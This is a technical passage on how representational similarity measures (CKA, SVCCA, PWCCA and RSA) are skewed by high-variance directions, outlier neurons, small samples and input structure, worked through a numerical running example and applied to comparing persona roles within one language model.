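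*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the disagreement precise by defining similarity relative to the transformations that a reader of the activations can perform. Two representations may therefore differ for a reader limited to a few transformations and be the same for one that can perform more. The corresponding test is stitching, in which the analyst maps one representation into the form of another and runs the rest of the network on the result. Allowing any rotation may give the network an ability it lacks, whereas inserting the activations unchanged tests the network as it is. Almudévar and Ortega prove that success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other, so an analyst who stitches role A into role B must also stitch role B into role A.

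## CKA: how a few high-variance directions or outliers decide the score

Even if an analyst only wants to know whether two roles arrange the items alike, and doesn't mind that CKA ignores location, CKA can mislead because it depends mostly on the few directions along which the items vary most. This is because CKA, when written in terms of principal directions, weights the match between each pair of directions, one from each role, by the product of their variances.

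### The running example

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes these weights as products of proportions of variance, which makes the running example easy to work out. The common direction holds half of the variance in each role, so that pair has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each of the other 100 directions holds 0.5% of the variance, so a pair of them has a weight of 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. Even if role B reproduced all 100 exactly, the matching pairs would add only 0.0025. The highest possible total is therefore 0.2525, and the denominator of CKA equals this maximum. Since the two roles agree only on the common direction,

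CKA = 0.25 / 0.2525 = 10,000 / 10,100 = 0.99

Half of each role's variance and 100 of its 101 directions are unrelated to the other role, although most readers would take a CKA of 0.99 to mean that the roles are nearly identical. If the roles instead shared the 100 small directions and differed on the large one, they would still share half of their variance, but CKA would be 100 / 10,100, or 0.01.

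The normalisation doesn't correct this imbalance because it adds up squared variances too. A direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much in both the numerator and the denominator. The shared direction can therefore dominate the score well before it holds half of the variance:

| Variance of the shared direction (100 unrelated directions have variance 1) | Its share of the variance | CKA |
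|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 23% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.99 |

When both roles have the same list of variances, the most a direction can contribute to CKA is the square of its share of the variance, multiplied by the participation ratio. In the running example, a direction with half the variance can contribute at most 0.5² × 3.96 = 0.99. When one direction holds nearly all the variance in each role, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the items' scores on those two directions, as Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) point out in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*.

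### Squared and unsquared weights

Other indices weight the directions less steeply. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared CKA with normalised Bures similarity (NBS). NBS is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. NBS adds up the singular values of XᵀY where CKA adds up their squares. Replacing the k-th principal component of a dataset with noise of equal variance gives

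CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²,  NBS ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σ λᵢ

The loss is quadratic in the component's variance for CKA and linear for NBS. In the running example, NBS is 100 / 200 = 0.5 whether the roles share the large direction or the 100 small ones.

Cloos and colleagues checked the two formulas on electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys, and the measured scores followed the predicted curves. They also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a recording. When they optimised for CKA, the synthetic data acquired the recording's largest component early and its smaller ones only when the score was already high. In one experiment, the monkeys were instructed to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the synthetic data's CKA with that recording was close to 1, a decoder identified the instruction less accurately from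 the synthetic data than from the recording. The researchers acknowledge that the optimisation method could partly explain the order in which components appear, but the formulas do not depend on that method.

Like CKA, NBS is unchanged by rotation, so it can't show whether two representations lie in the same directions of activation space. It does provide a check on whether a high CKA score comes from a few directions.

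### Deleting low-variance directions

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether the directions that CKA neglects matter. They deleted the principal components of a layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original layer. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

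In the last layer, CKA reached this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, leaving about 23 of 768. (The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that CKA fails to detect changes outside the top 10.) By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold with about 85% of components deleted, when probe accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted, when it was 75%.

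This insensitivity follows from the formula. The CKA between a matrix and a copy that keeps only its top k components is the square root of those components' share of Σ λᵢ². In the running example, a role with all 100 small directions deleted would still have a CKA of 0.995 with the intact role.

The 97% figure depends on a threshold taken from separately trained networks. Two prompts in one network will usually differ by less than that, so a within-network study could justify a stricter threshold, which would detect the deletion sooner. Ding and colleagues also ran a test that needs no threshold. They correlated each index with the loss in probe accuracy across 140 representations with different seeds and numbers of deleted components. The rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. When the representations came from different layers, CKA did slightly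 better than Procrustes distance and clearly better than PWCCA. CKA therefore measures large changes, such as those between layers, reasonably well, but it measures changes confined to low-variance directions poorly. Differences between personas may well be confined to such directions, since the top principal directions did not distinguish the 30 personas discussed earlier.

### Small changes barely lower the score

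CKA can also be high when no direction dominates. Suppose role B's activations are role A's plus a small change. The numerator and denominator of CKA both contain terms proportional to the change, and these cancel, so CKA falls only with the square of the relative change. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves this for comparisons between system prompts.

For example, suppose role A has many directions of equal variance, and role B adds an independent deviation to each direction, with a tenth of its standard deviation. CKA is then 1/1.01, or 0.99. The running example has the same score, so a CKA of 0.99 alone doesn't show whether every direction changed slightly or all but one changed completely.

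The change is measured relative to the whole matrix. If one direction holds 99% of the variance, the roles can differ completely in every other direction and the change is still small.

### A few items can dominate

A direction can have high variance because all the items are spread out along it, or because a few items lie very far from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues found an example of the second case when they compared layers within single image classifiers. In very deep or wide networks, long runs of consecutive layers had high CKA with one another and appeared as bright blocks on a heatmap. An earlier paper, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), showed that the layers in a block share a dominant first principal component and that removing this component nearly eliminates the block.

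The 2022 study traced the component to a small group of images that had similar backgrounds and produced much larger activations than the rest. The backgrounds were blue for one trained network and white for another. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values on the component eliminated the block in all three networks examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them. The high CKA scores within a block mostly reflected the same few images standing out at each layer. They were not evidence that the layers were redundant, because the layers in a block do different things to their input.

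Two roles can get a high CKA in the same way if the same few items stand out under both. If they stand out under only one, CKA falls. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive how far. Take two identical matrices of n items and move one item of average length further and further away in the second matrix. CKA tends to

√PR / (n − 1)

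where PR is the participation ratio of the original data. With 1,000 items and a participation ratio of 25, a single item can take the score from 1 to 0.005.

Moving a whole group of points has a similar effect at shorter distances. Davari and colleagues shifted the last-hidden-layer activations of an image classifier for all images of one class, in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both versions with more than 90% accuracy. A persona that shifted the activations for every harmful request by the same amount could produce a similarly low score even if a probe for harmfulness still worked.

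Such a low score reflects a real change in the distances between the classes, but the roles may still carry the same information in a usable form.

The same study also trained a network to have high CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. The training pushed part of one class far away from everything else, although the objective did not specify this way of raising the score. Davari and colleagues caution that some of the transformations they study may not arise in many applications. However, activations far larger than the rest are normal in language models.

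### Outliers that every role inherits

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined where these values occur. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. The outliers appear in two neurons, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Other models have them at slightly different tokens and in different neurons, but always in a few neurons that do not depend on the input. Vision Transformers often have them too, in fixed neurons but at varying image patches.

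The outliers barely depend on the text's content. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set four outliers to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values had no measurable effect. The model evidently relies on the outliers as constants that steer its attention, and the small variation around those constants has little effect.

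Outliers are a worse problem for CKA within one network than between two. Separately trained networks may have outliers in different places, but two personas run on the same weights and so have the same outlier neurons. In a left-to-right model, a token's activations also depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if every prompt opens with the same start marker, the activations there are identical for all items under all roles.

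Centring removes a constant only if the constant contributes equally to every row of the matrix, and the usual ways of building the matrix often prevent this.

If each row is a token, the first tokens form a small, distant group, and the largest principal direction separates them from the rest. Both roles have this group in the same rows, which pushes CKA towards 1.

If each row is an average over an item's tokens, the outlier's contribution depends on the item's length. An outlier of 2,500 adds 125 to the average of a 20-token prompt and 100 to the average of a 25-token prompt, while ordinary activations are below 1. The largest direction then mostly reflects prompt length, which is the same for paired items. Outliers also affect cosine similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens gave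 a similarity of about 1.000 for nearly any two words, including random pairs, until the analysis excluded the first token.

Outlier neurons may still dominate the variance in a matrix made only of first tokens when the texts open with different words. If the two outlier neurons of LLaMA2-7B have standard deviations of 141 and 83, and the other 4,094 neurons have standard deviations of about 0.5, the two would hold roughly 96% of the variance.

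Outliers can account for much less of the variance at the last token. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single neuron held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B at tokens carrying the text of a request. At the control token just before the reply, the outlier no longer dominated, and the participation ratios were 8.6 and 10.2. Analysts therefore have to check for outliers at the tokens they use rather than rely on a figure for the whole model.

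### How large the effect is in current models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five neurons dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, removing one neuron changed the similarities of random token pairs so much that the new values explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. The dominant neurons responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the text.

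Setting these neurons to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. But the collapse that Sun and colleagues observed probably occurred because they intervened in an early layer, where the outliers first appear and many later attention layers still depend on them. In either case, how these values vary between items is weak evidence of what the model does with the items.

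Newer models show the same pattern. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found that the largest average activation size of any neuron was 32 to 83 times the median. In ten models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component of a middle layer held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance across tokens. If both roles had the same variances, CKA would weight each component by the square of its variance, so even a component with 70% of the variance would have at least 84% of the weight. Its weight is lowest when the other 30% is all in one direction, which gives 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

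Yang and colleagues also show that models with a high CKA can behave very differently. Before any training, the middle layers of a small Qwen3 model and a larger one had a CKA of 0.99, while the models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a mathematics benchmark. A few outlier neurons accounted for most of this similarity. This comparison between networks is also informative about roles within one network. Two models descended from the same parent shared 93% of their top outlier neurons, and two roles of one network share all their neurons.

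### An outlier under one role only

An outlier can also make two roles look more different than they are. Suppose two roles match exactly in all 101 directions of the running example, but role B also has a direction with variance 1,000 that is unrelated to anything in role A. This extra direction lowers CKA from 1 to 0.10.

Changing the system prompt could lower CKA by moving an outlier. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break in the text has an outlier. If role A's system prompt contains a full stop, the outlier falls within that prompt. If role B has no system prompt, the outlier falls on the first full stop of the item. An analyst who averages over the item's tokens would then include the outlier for role B but not for role A. The low CKA would reflect the prompts' punctuation rather than any difference between the personas.

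### Ways of removing outliers

Researchers have dealt with outliers in several ways, and the choice can matter as much as the decision to remove them.

The simplest remedy is to exclude the first token. Delisle and Tan found that this reduced the first component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7%, so the first token was not the main source of that component's variance. Researchers therefore need to check the remedy on each model.

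Dropping neurons removes outliers wherever in the text they occur. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2's activations for clean and corrupted text, which is close to comparing two roles. Before computing CKA, they dropped the five neurons with the highest variance in the clean matrix from both matrices. Ranking by clean variance alone misses outliers that appear only for the corrupted text, and these could lower the score. Ranking neurons by their variance in both roles combined would avoid this.

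Yang and colleagues instead dropped the 1% of neurons with the largest average activations, between 15 and 40 neurons depending on the model. Variance is a better criterion for CKA, because centring already removes the effect of a neuron with a large average and almost no variance. Dropping these neurons still made the results more plausible, because the best-matching layers of the two models moved closer to the same relative depth.

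Standardising divides each neuron's centred activations by their standard deviation, so every neuron has variance 1. It doesn't require choosing how many directions to drop. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, it raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardising or removing the top seven principal components made word similarities match human ratings better. Standardising improved the match in nearly all layers. Removing components usually helped too, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and the results depended heavily on the number removed.

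Standardising can amplify noise, because it gives a nearly silent neuron the same variance as an active one. Its effect also depends on whether the large common direction is concentrated in one neuron or spread over many. If each direction in the running example had its own neuron, standardising would reduce CKA from 0.99 to 1/101, or about 0.01. If the common direction were spread evenly over all the neurons, standardising would leave it dominant. Removing the principal component would end its dominance in both cases.

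Dividing each role's activations by that role's own standard deviations erases any difference in how strongly the roles use a neuron. Using one set of standard deviations, computed from both roles together, preserves this difference.

### When a large direction is real content

The main objection to all these remedies is that a direction may have high variance because the network relies on it. The blue and white backgrounds were real properties of the images. In the running example, the common direction might track word frequency, and it would be odd to call two roles unrelated after deleting the main thing they share. A role's effect could also lie along a high-variance direction, for instance if the role separates harmful requests from harmless ones much more widely than the default assistant does.

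Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that outlier neurons matter for learning. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one's internal activations, then repeated the training with the outlier neurons left out of the comparison. Leaving them out reduced accuracy on the mathematics benchmark from 11.3% to 5.6%, and by 10 to 13 points in two other versions of the training that kept the comparison active throughout. This is a good reason not to treat the neurons as noise. It does not show that their variation between items carries content, because the small model was also no longer trained to match their correct constant values.

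The experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests a more direct test of whether the network uses the suspect direction. CKA depends only on variation between items, so an analyst can fix the direction at its average value under each role and run the rest of the network. If the outputs stay the same, the network doesn't use that variation, and the comparison can leave it out. If they change, the analyst can look for what the direction carries by correlating the items' scores on it with prompt length, word frequency or the answer.

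Since this test takes some effort and may give a mixed result, the sensible minimum is to report CKA with and without the largest directions, the participation ratio of each role, and the rule for choosing which directions to remove. Reblitz-Richardson applies a similar standard, that a sound measurement should lead to the same conclusion on raw and standardised activations. It did for OLMo-3, whose largest neuron held only 1.4% of the variance. Removing directions also raises the effective number of dimensions, which increases the bias from small samples, so both versions need enough items. In the running example, CKA would be 0.99 with the common direction and 0 without it, because the two roles share only word frequency.

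## SVCCA: equal weights, the variance cut-off and correlations forced by small samples

CKA gives the running example a score of 0.99 because of one direction out of 101. SVCCA can give the same data a score of 0.01 because it weights all retained directions equally. It can also give a score of 1, depending on how many directions the analyst retains.

### Where the variances drop out

Variance affects SVCCA only through the cut-off, which determines how many principal directions are kept, say k_A for role A and k_B for role B. The CCA step doesn't depend on variance, so a kept direction with variance 100 counts no more than one with variance 1.

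*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) shows how to calculate canonical correlations after truncation. The analyst correlates each of role A's score lists with each of role B's, which gives a k_A × k_B table. The singular values of this table are the canonical correlations that SVCCA averages.

### One dataset, several scores

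Each role in the running example has a total variance of 200, so a 99% cut-off must retain 198. That takes the common direction, which has a variance of 100, and 98 of the small directions, which have a variance of 1 each. Of the 99 canonical correlations, one is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1/99, or about 0.01. A 50% cut-off retains only the common direction, so the score is 1.

| Cut-off | Directions kept in each role | SVCCA |
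|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 51% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 21 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 81 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.01 |

These scores are all correct, because the roles agree on their largest direction and disagree on nearly all the others. But a reader who sees only the final score can't tell which of these facts it reflects. The score is also unstable when the common direction's share of the variance is close to the 50% cut-off. If that share were 49.9% in a particular sample, the rule would keep two directions and the score would be about 0.5.

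The SVCCA paper is ambiguous about whether the cut-off applies to variances or singular values, and the difference matters here too. In the running example, the singular values are proportional to 10 for the common direction and 1 for each of the others, 110 in total. The formula in the paper's appendix uses singular values, so a 50% cut-off keeps the 46 directions needed to reach 55. The score is then 0.02, whereas a 50% cut-off on variances gives 1.

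The ambiguity also affects the tutorial *Introduction* in the code released as Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which calculates a "fraction of variance explained" by adding up singular values. The code's main function also applies a second cut-off. By default, it averages only the largest correlations, up to 98% of the sum of all correlations. With unlimited items, this function would return 1 for the running example even after a 99% variance cut-off, because the single non-zero correlation makes up the whole sum.

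Equal weighting doesn't protect SVCCA from outliers either. Delisle and Tan found a component in Qwen-2.5-7B with 99.7% of the variance. A 99% cut-off would keep only that component, so SVCCA would depend on it as completely as CKA does.

### Correlations that equal 1 whatever the data

Too few items can force some canonical correlations to be exactly 1. After centring, each list of scores has n entries that add up to zero, so it lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Role A's lists span k_A of those dimensions and role B's span k_B. If k_A + k_B is greater than n − 1, the two spans can't avoid each other, and they have at least

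k_A + k_B − (n − 1)

dimensions in common. Any list of scores in the common part is both a weighted sum of role A's directions and a weighted sum of role B's, so the two sums correlate perfectly. This is why CCA gave exactly 1 for the three words and two neurons, where 2 + 2 exceeds 2 by 2 and so both correlations had to be 1.

In the extreme case, a role with n − 1 directions can reproduce any centred list of scores. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that an index that is invariant to all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as items. Without truncation, CCA on a Llama layer with 4,096 neurons would therefore need well over 4,096 items to measure anything, and more than 8,192 to avoid forced correlations.

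Scores are still too high with just enough items to avoid forced correlations. Suppose the roles are unrelated, and let p be the larger of k_A and k_B. A random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions has, on average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of its squared length inside a given p-dimensional subspace. The mean squared canonical correlation is an average of such fractions, so its expected value is p/(n − 1). With 99 directions and 200 items, this is 99/199, or about 0.5, although the true correlations are all zero.

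SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, which gives an even higher number. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) and *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) both describe the Wachter distribution, which the squared correlations of unrelated data follow when the samples are large. It implies these averages for two unrelated roles with 99 retained directions each:

| Items | Correlations forced to 1 | Mean squared correlation | SVCCA |
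|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 49 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The tutorial recommends five to ten times as many items as neurons. That is too few to take the score at face value, because unrelated roles still score 0.27 at about ten times. Song and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with 20 dimensions and 200 samples. Three of the true correlations were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the rest were zero, but the estimates did not show how many were nonzero.

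The tutorial also recommends computing the score of random data of the same size and comparing against it, which is more useful. Its example compares the same 500-neuron layer in two networks trained on handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. The mean canonical correlation was 0.41 for the networks and 0.19 for random data. After truncation to 20 directions, it was 0.73 for the networks and 0.04 for random data. Truncation therefore helped both by removing directions on which the networks disagreed and by lowering the score expected by chance.

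Song and colleagues prove that retaining more directions never lowers any individual canonical correlation and typically raises all of them. The average can still fall, because each extra direction adds another, usually smaller, correlation. Raising the variance cut-off can therefore increase or decrease SVCCA, and the direction of the change is not evidence about the roles.

### PWCCA's weights and the choice of reference role

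PWCCA is a compromise between counting all directions equally and letting the largest one dominate. It weights each direction by the sum of its absolute inner products with the neurons. If the directions are all spread over many neurons, these weights are roughly proportional to the directions' standard deviations. In the running example, the common direction then has a weight of 10 and the other 100 have a weight of 1 each, so PWCCA is 10/110, or about 0.09.

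Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into linear regression, which measures the share of one role's variance that the other role predicts. The indices can therefore be arranged by how steeply their weights rise with a direction's variance λ:

| Index | Weight of a direction | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, 99% cut-off | 1 if kept | 0.01 |
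| PWCCA | roughly √λ | 0.09 |
| Linear regression | λ | 0.50 |
| CKA | λ² | 0.99 |

PWCCA's weights also depend on how the directions are distributed over neurons. If the common direction were confined to one neuron and each of the others were spread over a hundred, the absolute inner products would give the others more weight and PWCCA would drop to about 0.01. So an outlier confined to one neuron can have far less influence on PWCCA than on CKA.

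PWCCA can give very different scores depending on which role supplies the weights. Suppose two roles share one direction and each also has a private one, with all the directions spread over many neurons. In role A, the shared direction has a standard deviation of 9 and the private one 1. In role B, the shared direction has a standard deviation of 1 and the private one 9. PWCCA is 0.9 with role A's weights and 0.1 with role B's. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry in a footnote, and Kornblith and colleagues add the two scores to deal with it. For two personas, reporting both scores is better, because an average of 0.5 would hide that the shared direction is large in one persona and small in the other.

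Weighting does not solve the small-sample problem. A correlation forced to 1 is still 1 after weighting, and PWCCA was 0.19 on the tutorial's random data, the same as the plain mean.

### Does noise from initialisation matter within one network?

The best-known criticism of CCA-type indices concerns separately trained networks. Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than even a large change in depth. CKA had this problem to a lesser degree and could distinguish another model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model.

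CCA can still match layers in Transformers. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated their layer-matching test on translation Transformers, PWCCA found the right sublayer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on where they recorded the activations, and linear CKA 74% to 96%. PWCCA's 11% on convolutional networks was evidently not typical. The test only ranks the layers of the other network, and PWCCA can rank them correctly even when it gives all of them low similarity scores.

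Two roles of one network have the same initialisation, so the criticism does not apply to them directly. But Ding and colleagues' explanation for their result suggests the opposite problem. They propose that random initialisation mainly changes unimportant, low-variance components, that layers of the same network easily preserve these components, and that CCA gives them too much weight. Two personas process the same items with the same weights, so they may well preserve many such components. SVCCA could then be high because both roles retain incidental details of the input. A score above the level for two separately trained networks would therefore be weak evidence of sharing. Comparing two wordings of the same persona's prompt would be better, because it shows how high the score is when the role hasn't changed.

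Not all low-variance differences are noise, either. Ding and colleagues studied 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, which is closer to the one-network case. They compared each model with the one that was most accurate on a test where overlapping words suggest the wrong answer. The rank correlation between distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.57 for PWCCA and 0.46 for CKA, although they had measured the distances on ordinary sentences. When the pretraining seed also varied, no index had a correlation above 0.25 on two other tests, so PWCCA's advantage may be limited to closely related models.

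### The case for SVCCA

SVCCA can detect agreement and disagreement in small directions that CKA misses. If the roles in the running example shared the 100 small directions and differed on the large one, CKA would be 0.01, but SVCCA with a 99% cut-off would be 98/99, or about 0.99. This sensitivity is useful when an analyst suspects that two personas differ only in subtle ways.

BonnerLab's neuroscience tutorial *Dealing with noisy data* (2023) points out that there is no fundamental reason for high-variance components to be signal and low-variance ones noise. This supports equal weighting but counts against SVCCA's first step, which discards directions purely because their variance is low. Song and colleagues similarly note that the components with the most variance within one dataset need not be the ones that correlate with the other. In one of their simulations, three correlated signals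 were weaker than two unrelated ones. Estimates of the real correlations were too low when fewer than five components were kept and too high when more than five were kept.

The analyst can choose the variance cut-off by checking canonical correlations on held-out items. The principal directions and canonical weights are fitted on one part of the items and applied unchanged to the rest, where the resulting scores are correlated. Correlations that arose by chance or were forced by the small sample in the first part average about zero in the second. All tokens from one sentence, and all variants of one prompt template, have to stay on the same side of the split, since otherwise the held-out items are not really new.

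Held-out correlations, by contrast, tend to be too low. With 200 items split in half and 99 directions retained, all the correlations in the fitting half are forced to 1. The choice of canonical weights is then arbitrary, and the test can miss a direction that the roles share. A low held-out score is therefore convincing only when the fitting half has many more items than directions.

An SVCCA score should be reported with the cut-off, whether it applies to variances or singular values, the number of directions kept for each role, and the number of items. The held-out correlations should also be reported, preferably as a full list, because one correlation of 1 and 98 of zero have almost the same average as 99 correlations of 0.01.

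## RSA: the choice of distance, and item structure that both roles inherit from the input

RSA leaves more choices to the analyst than CKA or SVCCA. The analyst decides how to measure the distance between two items and how to compare the two distance matrices, and these choices determine how much the large directions count. Like the other indices, RSA also depends on which items are used. When comparing two roles within one network, the choice of items can matter more than the formula, because both roles receive the same items.

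### The running example

Take squared Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation, and suppose the items' scores on each direction are normally distributed. The squared distance between two items is then a sum with one term per direction. For a direction with variance λ, that term varies from one pair of items to the next with variance 8λ². The common direction therefore contributes 8 × 100² = 80,000 to the variance of the distances, and the other 100 directions contribute 8 each, or 800 in total. Only the common part agrees between the roles, so

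r = 80,000 / 80,800 = 0.99

The factor of 8 cancels, which leaves 10,000 / 10,100, the same as for CKA. If the analyst first scales every direction to variance 1, each direction contributes 8 and the correlation is 8 / 808, or about 0.01, which is close to SVCCA's result.

| Distance | Comparison | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | Pearson | 0.99 |
| Euclidean | Pearson | 0.98 |
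| Either | Spearman | about 0.9 |
| Squared Euclidean, directions scaled to variance 1 | Pearson | 0.01 |

Spearman's correlation is a little lower because many pairs of items have nearly the same score on the common direction. The small directions then determine how those pairs rank, and the ranking differs between roles.

### When RSA and CKA agree

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances becomes linear CKA when the analyst centres each distance matrix, so that every row and column averages zero, and then compares the matrices by cosine similarity. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same result by a statistical argument. Two distances that share an item have correlated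 errors, and a cosine similarity that corrects for this is identical to linear CKA.

Ordinary RSA subtracts only the overall mean of the distances, which leaves an extra term. With many items,

covariance of the squared distances = 4 · HSIC + 2 · cov(‖x‖², ‖y‖²)

where ‖x‖² and ‖y‖² are an item's squared distances from the average item under role A and role B. CKA contains only the HSIC term. When all the scores are normally distributed, the second term is proportional to the first and the two indices coincide.

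CKA and RSA can also disagree almost completely. Suppose each role spreads its items evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated to the other role's, but the same half of the items lies further from the centre under both roles, at three times the squared distance of the rest. CKA is then 0, while Pearson RSA is 0.93. Prompt length could produce this pattern if short prompts gave more extreme activations under every role. With few items, the indices can also differ for no interesting reason. In the example with three words and two neurons, squared Euclidean distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.5, while CKA is 0.80.

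Comparing the raw distance matrices by cosine similarity, without centring, is a mistake for most purposes. Distances are never negative, so any two matrices look alike. Williams notes that three points in a plane cannot score below 1/3. The problem is much worse in high dimensions, where all the distances are about equal. Two unrelated roles with 100 directions of equal variance would score 0.98.

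Cosine distance between items raises a different problem because it measures angles from the origin and so depends on each role's mean activation, which Euclidean distance ignores. In the three-word example, role A's activations for "tax" and "river" are (3, 3) and (1, 1). These point the same way, so their cosine distance is zero, although their Euclidean distance is 2.83. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance raises Spearman's correlation between the roles from 0.5 to 0.87.

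When the mean is very long compared with the variation around it, cosine distance is roughly squared Euclidean distance computed without the component along the mean. The direction of the mean can therefore determine the RSA score, even though the mean is constant across items and carries no information about them. Suppose each role's mean in the running example is a hundred times as long as the standard deviation along the common direction. RSA with cosine distance is then about 0.01 if the mean points along that direction, and 0.99 if it points in an unrelated one.

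No choice of distance guarantees that an RSA score reflects what the network computes. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which small networks learned an easy and a hard classification task at once, from separate inputs, and performed both reliably. The easy task accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard task for about 5%. RSA with Euclidean distance scored these networks as very similar to networks trained on the easy task alone, and very different from networks trained on the hard task alone. Cosine distance gave similar results.

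### Structure that comes in with the items

Two requests about cooking share words, and two photographs of the sea share colours. A network that only passes on these similarities will place similar inputs close together under every role. The RSA matrices for both roles will then contain the same similarities, even if the network later processes the items differently in each.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random image classifiers by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. In the first layer, the CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images. After they removed the similarity of the input images, the order reversed, with 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

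Their method starts from three Gram matrices, K₀ for the raw inputs and K_A and K_B for the two representations. The analyst treats the entries of each matrix as one long list and regresses K_A on K₀ by least squares, which gives a single coefficient:

α_A = ⟨K₀, K_A⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

The analyst subtracts α_A K₀ from K_A, leaving the similarities that the inputs do not explain, and does the same for K_B with its own coefficient. The resulting matrices may have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have, so the analyst sets those to zero before computing CKA. The procedure for RSA is simpler: the analyst regresses the Euclidean distances on the distances between inputs and takes Spearman's correlation of the residuals.

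The 0.99 came from only 20 images, few enough to raise CKA on their own, but a larger test supported the same conclusion. Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs of trained ones on a standard set of test images, and counted how many trained pairs scored significantly above the random ones. Removing input similarity raised that share, averaged over the network's blocks, from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. It helped only in the earlier blocks, since no index could distinguish any trained pair from the random ones in the last four.

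Untrained language models also have similar representations. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) measured CKA between small GPT-2 models given the same English sentences. From the fifth block on, the average CKA was 0.67 for models with random weights, 0.69 for models trained on the same corpus of assembly code, 0.71 for those trained on Python, and 0.90 for those trained on English stories. Most of the similarity between the code models therefore appears without any training. Two roles within one network share weights as well as items, so a CKA of 0.7 between them would be very weak evidence that they share anything else.

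Inherited structure also makes scores from different item sets hard to compare. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each version with the original on sentences in that version's language. They expected lower similarity for languages further from English. The rank correlation between expected and measured similarity was −0.23 for raw CKA and 0.72 after they removed input similarity. Similarly, if CKA between two personas is higher on medical questions than on trivia, the difference may come from the questions rather than the personas.

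### Does the correction remove too much?

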